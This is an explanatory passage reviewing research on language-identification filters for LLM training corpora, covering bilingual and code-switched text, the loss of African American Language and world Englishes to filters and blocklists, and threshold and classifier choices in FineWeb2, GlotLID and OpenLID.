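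Briakou and colleagues counted an instance as bilingual if it had a run of at least ten English tokens and a run of at least five tokens in one of 44 other languages. The minimum for English was higher because CMX labels too many tokens as English. They left out instances in which CMX couldn't assign a language to more than 10% of the tokens.

To find translations, they split each bilingual instance into sentences and converted each sentence into a vector with LaBSE, a model that gives sentences with the same meaning similar vectors, even across languages. For every sentence in the language with fewer sentences, they found the closest sentence in the other. They counted the two as a translation pair if the vectors were close enough and the sentences passed some checks, such as neither being more than twice as long as the other.

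Briakou and colleagues tested the quality of the pairs by training a French-to-English translation system on 3.3 million of them. It scored 37.3 BLEU, against 38.1 for a system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard research collection, so most of the matches must have been real translations.

### What the search found

Bilingual text appeared in 1.4% of PaLM's training instances, and 0.34% of the instances contained at least one translation pair. Briakou and colleagues report over 30 million pairs across 44 languages, although their counts for the individual languages add up to about 28 million. French, German and Spanish account for 18 million pairs, while Gujarati has the fewest, with 5,333.

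The overall bilingual share of 1.4% understates how common bilingual text is for some languages. In PaLM's training data, an estimated 6% of the instances containing French also contained English, compared with 16% for Hindi. A filter that assigns one label per page could label many of those Hindi passages as English, leaving them out of a Hindi dataset.

Briakou and colleagues also read 100 of the English–French instances and sorted them by hand.

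| Kind of instance | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text in the two languages | 24 | A French biography of Picasso beside an English blog post |
| References | 21 | An English history of mechanics that cites Lagrange's French titles |
| Translations | 20 | A mathematics abstract in both languages |
| Related text that isn't a translation | 20 | An English essay discussing a French novel it quotes |
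| Code-switching | 10 | Players of a video game answering each other in French and English |
| Errors | 5 | One of the languages wasn't English or French |

These call for different treatment, but a page label treats them all alike. References are a normal part of English scholarly writing, and a developer of an English corpus would hardly want to lose them. The unrelated text is mostly an accident of page layout. The shares are rough, since a figure of 20% from a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The matching program found translation pairs in 29% of all French instances, and chance could just about explain the difference from 20%.

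Briakou and colleagues call their counts a lower bound, mainly because they looked only for English paired with one of 44 languages, so a page in French and German isn't counted. CMX also can't handle three languages in one text. If a text mixes English, French and a little German, it labels the German words as one of the other two languages or as undefined. The method also misses foreign phrases shorter than five tokens and translations of single words, as in a dictionary. Where Google's 2,048-token blocks cut a document in two, a sentence and its translation may end up in different instances. CMX's mistakes inflate the counts, but in the French sample they were only 5%.

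### Training without the bilingual text

To measure how much this text contributes to translation, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on samples with the same mix of text. About 0.5% of the training blocks contained translations, 1% contained other bilingual text, 14.1% contained text in other languages and 84.4% contained English. They removed one kind of text after another, replacing it with more of the remaining kinds so that every model trained on the same amount.

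The table gives average BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no examples in the prompt and with five.

| Training text | 1 billion, no examples | 1 billion, five examples | 8 billion, no examples | 8 billion, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 14.8 | 24.0 | 30.4 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 8.9 | 22.2 | 27.4 |
| No bilingual text | 3.9 | 6.1 | 22.4 | 25.9 |
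| English only | 1.1 | – | 17.3 | – |

Without the translations, the small model lost 7.4 BLEU, well over half its score. The larger one lost 1.8 here and between 2 and 3 in several other conditions. (The table omits two published scores for the English-only models. In every row of the paper's results, the five-example score for "English only" is identical to the one for "no bilingual text", which looks like a copying error.)

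The experiment is weak evidence that translations hardly matter to a model of PaLM's full size, which is more than 60 times larger than the bigger test model. Both test models saw the same amount of text, and Briakou and colleagues think the larger one was probably under-trained. For most of the 44 languages, even the models trained on everything translated too poorly for the experiment to be very informative.

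The larger English-only model still reached 17.3 BLEU, though its translation ability was limited to languages written in the Latin alphabet. Briakou and colleagues suggest that it learned from similarities between the languages and from foreign text their tools had missed, of the kind that generally gets into English corpora.

*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* adds an experiment that separates the kinds of bilingual text. Its corpus came from FineWeb-Edu and FineWeb2, two web corpora whose developers had already filtered them by language. About 2% of the corpus was still bilingual. The researchers ran fastText on each sentence and flagged pages where the second language held more than roughly 2% of the total score, which left 5% of the corpus. A large language model then confirmed which pages were really bilingual and sorted them:

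- 72% mixed the languages in related text
- 14% were translations
- 14% combined unrelated text

Removing all the bilingual pages more than halved the BLEU score of these 1.35-billion-parameter models, from 22.3 to 9.8. Putting back only the translations raised it to 20.2, while putting back only the related mixed text raised it to 12.4. So most of the benefit of the bilingual pages came from the small share that contained translations. The 72% isn't comparable with Briakou and colleagues' 10% for code-switching, because it also covers articles with foreign quotations and terms.

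### Accuracy on code-switched sentences

The classifiers that pipelines use have difficulty finding such text. Burchell and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it named exactly the languages in the sentence. OpenLID was correct on 93% of the FLORES sentences, but on only 0.6% to 3.7% of the mixed sentences in six language pairs. It usually left out a language rather than naming a wrong one. In the Turkish–English set it recognized Turkish in 95% of the sentences that contained it, and English in 3%. Ojo and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested five identifiers on ten sets of mixed text. The best result was 16%, for OpenLID on Basque–Spanish.

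Burchell and colleagues also trained a variant that scores each language independently, without the softmax that makes the scores sum to one. It did better, labeling 2% to 15% of the mixed sentences correctly, but it more often added languages that weren't there.

MaskLID needs no new training. It finds the main language of a sentence, removes the words that fit that language well and runs the classifier again on the rest. With GlotLID, this raised the number of correct answers on 333 Turkish–English sentences from 4 to 91. Radoła and colleagues improved the method by also training the classifier on single words, and by searching for the best assignment of all the words at once instead of removing them in rounds. The table gives their results, with those for mixed sentences averaged over eight language pairs.

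| Method | Mixed sentences correct | Single-language sentences correct |
|---|---|---|
| GlotLID, one label | 0% | 97% |
| GlotLID, every label above 0.1 | 6% | 95% |
| GlotLID with MaskLID | 30% | 76% |
| Improved classifier with MaskLID | 39% | 94% |
| Improved classifier with full search | 54% | 88% |

The last method looks much less useful when mixed sentences are rare. It names the right language for 99% of single-language sentences, so most of its errors on them must come from adding a second language that isn't there. If 20 of 1,000 sentences in a crawl are mixed, it would get about 11 of them right and wrongly report a second language in more than 100 of the others. It is also too slow for a whole crawl, taking about 25 seconds to process 80 sentences on a desktop computer.

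Larger neural networks do better. Hong, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *MixLID*, trained a transformer to label every token in 111 languages. On mixed text in 11 language pairs, it labeled 93.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 54.6% for CLD3 and 33.6% for MaskLID. Training on single-language text alone gave 53.8%, and a second round of training on mixed text raised this to 93.2%. Part of the mixed training text came from the same collection as the test, which may inflate the result, but the model reached 94.5% on a separate benchmark with three pairs. Danish–English was the hardest pair, at 83.3%.

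People also disagree about what counts as mixed. Russian loanwords are common in Kazakh, and *Loanword or Switch?* (2026) found that a simple rule that looked for Kazakh and Russian letters in the same message flagged 27,628 of 241,576 Telegram messages. Checking by hand left 460 genuine switches, or 1.7% of the flagged messages. A classifier trained on human labels estimated that 4.9% of a larger collection of comments and reviews was mixed. The estimate depends on how annotators distinguish borrowing a word from changing language.

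### Lines or whole pages

Labeling each line separately catches a French paragraph on an English page, but the classifier makes more mistakes because it has less text to work with. Line labels also split pages up. In older versions of OSCAR, which used them, a page with an English text and its French translation ended up as English lines in one corpus and French lines in another. This is a loss for a multilingual model, because the translation experiments depended heavily on having both versions together, but a filter for an English-only model is meant to remove the French.

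In the 2022 version of OSCAR, Abadji and colleagues used line labels to classify whole pages. They put a page in a separate multilingual corpus if it had at least five lines and two to five languages in balanced amounts. With two languages, each had to make up at least a third of the text, and with three, at least a quarter. (These thresholds follow their worked example. Their formula divides by the number of lines instead, probably by mistake.) The multilingual corpus contains 12 gigabytes of text. English appears in many of its pages, which they think could be due to menus and other boilerplate. Some of the common language pairs, such as Czech and Slovak, may come from misidentified lines.

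For all other pages, the largest language's score falls in proportion to the amount of other text. If 68% of a page is English, with an average confidence of 0.85, its score is 0.58, just under the minimum of 0.6. If the other 32% is French, that is just short of a third, so the pipeline drops the page. A whole-page fastText score would probably have kept it as English. Abadji and colleagues changed the threshold and the crawl as well as the unit of classification, so comparing the old and new corpora can't show which unit is more accurate.

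*The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) describes how a pipeline for South Slavic corpora identifies the language of both documents and paragraphs. Even a line can be too coarse a unit. When Ortiz Suarez and colleagues built CommonLID, they found lines with several languages and no main one.

Some developers therefore check individual words. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) filtered its training text in two steps to keep only one language. It first dropped sentences that a classifier assigned to the target language with a confidence below 0.7, then removed any remaining sentence in which more than about 5% of the words were labeled as another language. In Indonesian, the second step removed about 48 million sentences that had passed the first. Some of these were probably entirely Indonesian, because a single mislabeled word puts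 a sentence of fewer than 20 words over the limit.

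## African American Language in English corpora

English filters also discard some English text. Researchers have studied this most closely for African American Language (AAL), also called African American English, which many but not all African Americans speak, as do some other people. Its grammar allows *he at home* for "he is at home" and *he be driving* for "he is usually driving". Language identifiers learn mostly from edited text, where such sentences are rare.

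### Tweets called Danish

Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, tested four language identifiers on 20,000 tweets, half with language typical of African American neighborhoods and half with language typical of white ones. Because long tweets are easier to identify and the two groups differ in length, they sorted the tweets into four length bands and drew 2,500 from each group in each band. They read several hundred tweets and found that nearly all were in English, so they counted any other label as an error.

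The table shows the percentage of tweets that each identifier labeled as non-English. The first number in each cell is for African American-aligned tweets and the second is for white-aligned tweets.

| Identifier | Up to 5 words | 6–10 words | 11–15 words | Over 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 32.0 / 29.2 | 15.4 / 8.4 | 7.0 / 2.0 | 3.8 / 0.2 |
| IBM Watson | 37.2 / 22.1 | 8.1 / 4.3 | 3.6 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 0.4 |
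| Microsoft Azure | 12.4 / 5.8 | 1.5 / 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.1 |
| Twitter's own | 46.0 / 26.3 | 12.5 / 8.5 | 4.3 / 4.0 | 1.5 / 4.9 |

The African American-aligned tweets had a higher error rate than the white-aligned tweets in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The gap in percentage points shrinks as tweets get longer, but the ratio between the error rates doesn't always shrink. Among tweets longer than 15 words, langid.py rejected about 95 of the 2,500 African American-aligned tweets and about five of the white-aligned ones.

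langid.py was more than 99.9% confident that "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" was Danish. *Af* and *den* are both common Danish words, which probably explains the label. A lower confidence threshold wouldn't rescue such a tweet, because the identifier leaves almost no probability for English.

Most web pages are far longer than 15 words, so these results suggest that a filter working on whole pages loses little AAL. This doesn't apply to short posts, and 41.7% of the African American-aligned tweets in the full collection had five words or fewer. Some corpora store posts separately, and Soldaini and colleagues got better models from Reddit when they treated each comment as its own document. If a pipeline filters such comments by language, the left side of the table applies. However, none of the four identifiers is fastText, and the commercial ones may have changed since 2017.

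### How the detector picks out AAL

Nearly all the later evidence depends on the tool that sorted those tweets. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, built it from 59.2 million geolocated tweets from the United States. They looked up the racial and ethnic makeup of each neighborhood in census data. A statistical model then learned four sets of word frequencies, for African American, white, Hispanic and Asian populations, and estimated how much of each tweet came from each set.

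The model uses individual words, not grammar. Spellings such as *iont* ("I don't") and *talmbout* ("talking about") count heavily because they are 931 and 810 times as probable under the African American word frequencies as under the other three. Blodgett and colleagues checked that the tweets the model selected contained known features of AAL. For example, the construction *I be tripping* was about 12 times as common in them as in the white-aligned tweets. In this first study, langid.py labeled 13.2% of the African American-aligned tweets as non-English, compared with 7.6% of the white-aligned ones.

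### The share of AAL in twelve corpora

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran this detector over 12 open corpora of mainly English text. They counted a document as AAL if AAL was its most likely variety. They sampled 250 gigabytes from each of the four largest corpora.

| Corpus | Share of documents identified as AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
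| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 0.03% |
| Dolmino, the smaller of two mixes | 0.03% |
| Dolmino, the larger mix (sample) | 0.02% |
| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

Two of the figures are doubtful. Deas and colleagues' document counts work out to 0.39% for RedPajama-v2 and 0.13% for the larger Dolmino mix. They may have averaged the shares of separate files instead of dividing the totals, which would give a different result.

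Deas and colleagues conclude that AAL is underrepresented compared with the US population. That is surely true, but it doesn't show that filters are the cause, because the corpora contain English from all over the world and many AAL speakers write mainstream English online. A fair baseline would be AAL's share of the crawl before any filtering, which the study doesn't measure.

Comparisons between the corpora suggest that the language filter accounts for little of the variation in their share of African American Language. Dolma requires a fastText score of 0.5 and RefinedWeb requires 0.65, yet the share is 0.12% in both. FineWeb uses the same threshold as RefinedWeb but has a quarter of its share. FineWeb-Edu keeps only the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational, and that step cut the share about thirtyfold. The comparisons are rough because the corpora also differ in their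 sources and the years they cover.

### Under half of the detected texts were AAL

Three native speakers of AAL with training in linguistics or computational linguistics then read 1,054 of the texts that the detector found in C4. They marked whether each text contained any recognizable feature of AAL, and agreed with each other fairly well.

| Probability of AAL, according to the detector | Documents in C4 | Confirmed by readers |
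|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

Weighted by the number of documents, readers confirmed about two in five of those the detector had flagged as AAL. The detector was right less often when its confidence was higher. Many of the false positives were lists of search terms and the names of artists such as Lil Wayne. Such errors are expected from a detector that looks only at single words, because a list of rappers consists almost entirely of words it associates with African American neighborhoods, while a real conversation in AAL also contains many words that all English speakers use.

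The readers' check also covers only five bands, which add up to about 60,000 of the 280,604 C4 documents that the detector labeled AAL. In the rest, AAL was presumably the most likely of the four varieties but had a probability below one half, and nobody checked how many of them are AAL.

Even the confirmed texts weren't all written by AAL speakers. The readers thought 51% of those in C4 were unlikely to come from a native speaker, and some were posts in which companies imitated AAL to sell something. About 12% of all the detected documents in C4 shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. The readers also judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but they agreed on this no more often than expected by chance.

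### Sixteen filters

Deas and colleagues tested whether 16 automated filters disfavor AAL. They took texts from RedPajama-v2 that the detector rated at least 80% likely to be AAL, and an equal number that it rated at least 80% likely to be White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans and with most edited writing, such as Wikipedia. Thirteen of the filters gave the AAL texts a lower average score, which makes those texts more likely to be removed.

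Only one of the 16 filters identifies language, using the kind of fastText identifier that RefinedWeb uses, and it was among the 13. The table describing the filters cites the langid.py paper for it, so it is slightly unclear which tool the study used. The other 15 judge quality or toxicity, and four of those are probably separate scores from a single tool.

To put the filters on a common scale, they converted every score $x$ into a z-score, which counts how many standard deviations the score lies from that filter's average:

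$$z = \frac{x - \text{average}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

Converting the scores to z-scores hides how many texts a filter would remove. Suppose, as an invented example, that the English scores of both groups together average 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and that the AAL texts average 0.96 and the others 0.98. The average z-scores are then −0.5 and +0.5, which looks like a large gap, but a filter with a threshold of 0.65 would drop hardly any text from either group. If the scores were lower, the same filter could drop many texts at the same gap in z-scores. Deas and colleagues don't report how many texts fell below any threshold.

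The result has three other weaknesses as evidence about language filters:

- Texts with a probability above 0.8 are the ones the readers confirmed least often in C4, at about 30%. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "AAL" in the test was something else, such as lists of names, which language identifiers tend to score low whatever the dialect.
- The AAL texts were shorter, with an average length of 510 against 785. Short texts usually get less certain labels.
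- RedPajama-v2 came out of the CCNet pipeline, which sorts pages by their fastText label. Any AAL that fastText had failed to recognize as English was already missing from the English text.

The first two weaknesses would exaggerate the gap and the third would hide part of it, so its size remains unknown. Its direction is more believable because it matches the results on tweets.

A second test compared AAL from transcribed conversations, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. The test included no mainstream English conversations or tweets, so it shows differences between genres of AAL. Deas and colleagues note that transcribed AAL conversations are rare online, and think the choice of sources may affect the amount of AAL in a corpus more than filtering does.

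A more useful test would have been to count how many of the 11,787 transcripts scored below 0.5 or 0.65 for English. The transcripts came from a research collection of real AAL speech, so this count would have estimated the loss directly, without a detector.

### The blocklist in C4

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared AAL in two versions of C4, one with 395 million documents and one with 365 million. The only difference between them was a blocklist, which deletes every page that contains any word on a list of "bad" words, so the comparison does not measure the effect of language identification. The paper used the same dialect detector to label the documents.

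| Most likely variety | Share removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other English | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

Both versions had already passed through C4's language filter, which is separate from the blocklist. The 42% therefore measures what the blocklist removed from pages that the language filter had accepted as English. The counts by Deas and colleagues show a similar loss, from 447,032 AAL documents to 280,604, or 37%.

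The list began as a way to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. It includes "sex" and a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, so it can flag ordinary conversation. In a sample of 100,000 deleted documents, only 31% belonged to groups of largely sexual content, while others dealt with medicine, science or law. Some of the deleted pages that the dialect detector labeled "African American English" must have been explicit keywords or song titles, so the 42% deletion rate may not hold for AAL that people wrote themselves.

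Dodge and colleagues also released a third version of C4 without any of the cleaning steps, but even that one contains only text identified as English, so none of the three versions can show how much AAL the language filter rejected.

### English from other parts of the world

Soldaini and colleagues provide the best evidence in favor of fastText. They audited Dolma's filter on the International Corpus of English, a collection of speech and writing that local experts assembled from places including India, Jamaica, Singapore, the Philippines and East Africa. The filter kept every document at Dolma's threshold of 0.5 and would have kept most of them even at 0.9.

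That is reassuring about national varieties of English and people who use English as a second language. It is less informative about the web, because linguists chose the texts, which contain no menus, product codes or paragraphs in other languages.

For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used the places named there to assign a country to most of the sites, and scored one other page from each site with fastText, CLD2, CLD3 and langdetect. They simulated a filter that removed the lowest-scoring pages, about 5% of the total for CLD2 and 10% for fastText. CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe.

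Part of this difference comes from subject matter, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites were in a single group of pages about equipment and product quality. But after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length, Asian pages still had the lowest English scores with all four identifiers. When they read the paragraphs that had lowered the scores, they found that some were English paragraphs that the identifiers had mislabeled, full of names of products, people and places. Others were in another language, such as Chinese text on an otherwise English page.

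Names also lower the scores of pages unrelated to dialect or region. The tenth of pages that fastText scored lowest included 21% of the pages about women's fashion, and the low-scoring pages in such groups mostly listed products. This supports the suspicion that lists of names, rather than AAL, lowered some of the scores in the test of 16 filters.

The simulation can't show how often a real pipeline wrongly discards English. It removes a fixed share of pages however high their scores, so a page in the bottom tenth may still have scored well above 0.65. Lucy and colleagues also started from pages that fastText had already scored above 0.5, so the data excluded the worst mistakes.

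Finding those mistakes would require reading the pages that a filter rejects, which none of these studies did. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a fastText English filter kept 28.2% of the tokens in a web crawl. If 1% of the rejected tokens were English, the filter would have lost about 2.5% of all the English in the crawl. Short, informal or mixed pages would probably be lost most often.

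There seem to be no comparable measurements for Scots, Nigerian Pidgin or learner English, but the possible errors depend partly on which languages the identifier has labels for. lid.176 has a label for Scots, so a page of Scottish English with many Scots words could have some of its probability assigned to Scots and fall below the threshold for English. It has no label for Nigerian Pidgin, and Pidgin pages will often pass as English. At least one probably did so in C4, which uses langdetect. The supposed hip hop lyrics that Deas and colleagues quote from C4 include a passage starting "You go dey hear", which looks like Pidgin. An identifier with a Pidgin label can also mislabel English as Pidgin, as happened with product descriptions in Google's 2020 crawl.

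## FineWeb and FineWeb2: choosing a classifier and a threshold

Hugging Face built two corpora from the same crawl, using a single language threshold to divide the pages. FineWeb contains the pages that passed as English, and FineWeb2 starts from the pages that didn't. FineWeb2 also tested its classifier and thresholds by training a model on each version of the text, which few others have done.

### FineWeb's threshold of 0.65

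In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) extracted the text of 96 Common Crawl snapshots and kept documents that lid.176 scored as English at 0.65 or higher. They took this threshold and a blocklist of adult sites from RefinedWeb. These steps and some quality filters left 36 trillion tokens, which deduplication and further filtering reduced to 15 trillion.

FineWeb trained more than 70 small models to test its design choices. It tested the 0.65 language threshold only in combination with the blocklist and the quality filters. The combination improved the model, but this result doesn't show how much the threshold contributed, or whether 0.5 or 0.8 would have worked better.

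About 40% of all documents passed, and FineWeb2 started from the other 60%. Splitting the crawl this way loses or misplaces some pages. An English page with a score of 0.6 fails FineWeb's filter, and FineWeb2 excludes English, so the page probably ends up in neither corpus or in the corpus of some other language. A Nigerian Pidgin page that lid.176 scores as English stays in FineWeb and never reaches a classifier that could recognize it. Neither team counted such pages.

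### GlotLID

For the remaining 60%, the developers needed a classifier with far more labels than lid.176, so they chose version 3 of GlotLID, which covers 1,880 languages. It uses the fastText method with larger settings than lid.176. *GlotLID* (Kargaran, Imani and colleagues, 2023) gives each word and n-gram a vector of 256 numbers, compared with 16, and includes n-grams of up to five characters.

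The first version was trained on sentences in 1,832 languages from Wikipedia, news sites, translations, storybooks and religious texts. The training data mostly excluded web crawls because their labels are unreliable. To keep large languages from dominating, each language was sampled in proportion to its share of the data raised to the power 0.3, so a language with 10,000 times as much text as another supplied only about 16 times as many training sentences. This is a compromise between the unbalanced training of lid.176 and the fully balanced training of Google's 2020 model.

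GlotLID has a separate label for each script a language uses, so a pipeline can treat Standard Arabic in Arabic script differently from Standard Arabic in Latin letters. It also has labels for unsupported scripts and common kinds of junk, such as misrendered PDFs and text in the wrong encoding. The first version of GlotLID had no way to reject an unfamiliar script. Its Cherokee training data didn't include any text in the Cherokee syllabary, and it labeled many Cherokee sentences as Mandarin.

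Kargaran and colleagues compared that first version with lid.176 on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The table shows the average F1 and false positive rate over the 124 languages that both cover. The test text also included languages that lid.176 doesn't cover, as a real crawl would.

| Threshold | lid.176: F1 | lid.176: false positives | GlotLID: F1 | GlotLID: false positives |
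|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.566 | 0.79% | 0.868 | 0.30% |
| 0.3 | 0.644 | 0.25% | 0.879 | 0.26% |
| 0.5 | 0.647 | 0.14% | 0.890 | 0.21% |

GlotLID has a much higher F1 at every threshold, but at a threshold of 0.5, lid.176 produces fewer false positives, which matter most for a rare language. Part of lid.176's low F1 comes from text in languages it has no label for. Giving both classifiers the list of languages in the test raised lid.176's F1 from 0.566 to 0.739 and GlotLID's from 0.868 to 0.927.

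In the same paper, Kargaran and colleagues tested how base rates affect GlotLID's accuracy. On a balanced test set, only 34% of the sentences it labeled Spanish were Spanish. When they made the Spanish part 100 times larger, closer to its share of the web, this rose to 99%. For small languages with a large relative, the share of correct labels fell instead. With 100 times as much Tibetan in the test set, only 9% of the sentences labeled Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, were correct, down from 91%.

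### Training a model on each classifier's selection

Scores like these don't show which classifier produces better training text. FineWeb2 tested this in nine languages (Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish). For each language, it trained one 1.46-billion-parameter model on the pages that lid.176 assigned to that language and another on the pages that GlotLID assigned to it. It applied no threshold, so it included pages however low their classifier scores were.

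They tested the models on 84 benchmarks, chosen from 197 candidates because they gave stable results early in training. To make the benchmarks comparable, they rescaled each score so that random guessing counts as zero:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}.$$

A model that answers 40% of four-option questions correctly scores (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 20%. The final score is an average over types of task, such as reading comprehension and general knowledge.

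Models trained on data selected with GlotLID were better in higher-resource languages, while those trained on data selected with lid.176 were slightly better in low-resource ones. The developers class only Swahili and Telugu as low-resource. They chose GlotLID anyway because it covers many more languages.

The comparison was probably unfair to GlotLID in the languages where it lost. lid.176 seldom assigns rare labels, so its Swahili pages are likely to be fairly clean even without a threshold. GlotLID assigns these labels more often and depends more on a threshold to remove the mistakes, as the next experiment suggests.

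### A threshold for each language

CC-100 and mC4 use one threshold for all their languages, but classifiers aren't equally confident in every language. A language with a close relative gets lower scores even when the label is right, because the relative takes some of the probability. The FineWeb2 developers therefore set the threshold $t$ for each language from the scores $X$ of the pages that received its label:

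$$t = \max\{0.3,\ \min\{0.9,\ \text{median}(X) - \sigma(X)\}\}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. The rule sets the threshold $\sigma$ below the median score, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9.

For example, if a language has a median score of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the threshold is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. If the median is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.30, the subtraction gives 0.15, which the rule raises to 0.3.

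To check the rule, the developers trained models on 30 billion tokens of text filtered at a series of thresholds. Most steps from one threshold to the next removed about another 5% of the text. The table compares the best-scoring threshold in each language with the one the rule produces.

| Language | Best threshold tested | Text removed at that threshold | Threshold from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
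| Arabic | 0.900 | 5.4% | 0.88 |
| Chinese | 0.895 and 0.937 (tied) | 25–30% | 0.74 |
| French | 0.932 | 20% | 0.82 |
| Hindi | 0.483 and 0.557 (tied) | 5–10% | 0.68 |
| Russian | 0.918 | 5% | 0.90 |
| Swahili | 0.544 | 70% | 0.30 |
| Telugu | 0.701 | 25% | 0.70 |
| Thai | 0.961 | 5% | 0.90 |
| Turkish | 0.866 | 10% | 0.88 |

Arabic and Russian scored best with thresholds above 0.8, which removed little text. For Swahili, the developers favor a threshold around 0.3, which removes almost 65% of the text and gave a score of 10.9%, compared with 8.8% without a threshold. Their best Swahili run scored 11.6% with a threshold of 0.544, which removed 70% of the text. By the developers' count, the rule falls within the best range for seven of the nine languages and outside it for Chinese and Hindi.

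The evidence for the exact values is weak, however. The developers seem to have trained one model per threshold, and the scores fluctuate. In Turkish, raising the threshold from 0.704 to 0.724 removed another 1.1% of the text, and the score fell from 10.3% to 9.3%. Removing so little text is unlikely to lower the score by a full point, so differences of that size may be chance. In Hindi and Thai, the best threshold beat having no threshold by 0.1 points. Given these results, the miss for Hindi means little, and so do several of the hits.

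The limits of 0.3 and 0.9 also determine the thresholds for Swahili, Russian and Thai. A threshold of 0.186 removed half of the Swahili text, so the median Swahili score was about 0.186. Subtracting anything from that gives a value well below 0.3, so the Swahili threshold is the lower limit, while the Russian and Thai thresholds are the upper limit. The developers defined the rule after looking at the results for these nine languages, so its success on them isn't an independent test. They also compared the finished corpus with others on five further languages, where it gave the best models in three, but that tested the whole pipeline rather than the rule alone.

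Swahili is a convincing case for setting a different threshold for each language. A fixed threshold of 0.7 would have removed more than 70% of the Swahili text but only 3% of the Arabic.

### Better models or correct labels?

These experiments measure how well a model performs after training, not how accurate the labels are. A page of menus and product names in correct French gets a low classifier score, and dropping it may improve the model even though the label was right. Conversely, a few percent of text in a related language may not noticeably lower a model's benchmark scores.

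Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the test also doesn't measure the effect of having less text after a strict threshold, even one that discards 70% of it. A developer who wants as much Swahili as possible would have to consider that loss. The finished FineWeb2 has about 570 million words of Swahili and 589 billion of Russian.

To check the language labels directly, the FineWeb2 developers asked native speakers to label 2,000 random documents in each of three smaller languages, before and after the final word-list filter.

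| Language | Correct before the word list | Correct after | Correct documents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| Gilaki (northern Iran) | 2.1% | 27.2% | 95.2% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% | 88.6% |

The Moroccan Arabic result is worrying because the finished corpus has 2.4 million documents under that label, about twice as many as under Swahili. If the sample is representative, only about 100,000 of the 2.4 million are in Moroccan Arabic. FineWeb2 attributes the errors to GlotLID's training data, which represents the language poorly.

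Bad training data also led GlotLID to assign 2 terabytes of text to Dagbani, a language of Ghana with about a million speakers. That is more than the 1.5 terabytes of German in the finished corpus. Most of the supposed Dagbani was English and German. A filter that requires at least two very common Dagbani words on each page removed almost none of it. The developers had taken those words from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where many articles are untranslated copies of English ones, so the list was full of English words. After they cleaned the Wikipedias and rebuilt the list, the same filter removed over 99% of the text labeled Dagbani.

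GlotLID was trained partly on Wikipedia, which may be why it mislabeled English as Dagbani. An error in one source can therefore get past both the classifier and the filter meant to check its labels.

### Bibles in the small corpora

Bible and Wikipedia text dominates most of FineWeb2's small corpora, and more of it comes from Bible sites than from Wikipedia. The developers counted only the most common of these websites, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. In the final dataset, 642 of the 1,868 corpora have 100 documents or fewer.

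There are two likely reasons, and they are hard to separate. For many languages, a Bible translation may be most of what exists online. But Bibles were also the only text GlotLID's developers could train on for about 1,500 languages, as *OpenLID-v3* explains. A classifier trained only on scripture in a language will probably give a higher score to another Bible chapter than to a football forum, so the filter keeps the chapter and drops the forum. Reading the rejected pages for a few of these languages would show how much everyday text the filter loses, but the developers didn't report doing this.

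### OpenLID-v3 and the HPLT corpora

HPLT, a European project that publishes web corpora in nearly 200 languages, uses its own fastText classifier, OpenLID. HPLT 3.0 used the second version, OpenLID-v2, and half of its "Bosnian" text turned out to be Serbian. Serbian is written in both Cyrillic and Latin script, but OpenLID-v2 had a Serbian label only for Cyrillic, so it labeled Latin-script Serbian pages as Bosnian or Croatian. The label for Ligurian, a language of northwestern Italy, had become what the developers call a "trash bin" for text that fit no other label.

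A group at the University of Oslo released OpenLID-v3, which covers 194 languages, in February 2026 to fix these problems. The group added labels for Serbian in Latin script and for Francoprovençal, which OpenLID-v2 had labeled as Ligurian. They also added training data for about twenty languages, such as Danish, that the old version confused with others. They merged some labels that the classifier couldn't tell apart, including eight kinds of Arabic and two of Persian. Merging improves the scores because the classifier no longer has to make these distinctions, so the new version can't identify Moroccan Arabic.

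A new "not a language" label, trained on GlotLID's examples of noise, replaces the trash bins. The group also considered a label for all unsupported languages but rejected it because most of the available examples were Bibles.

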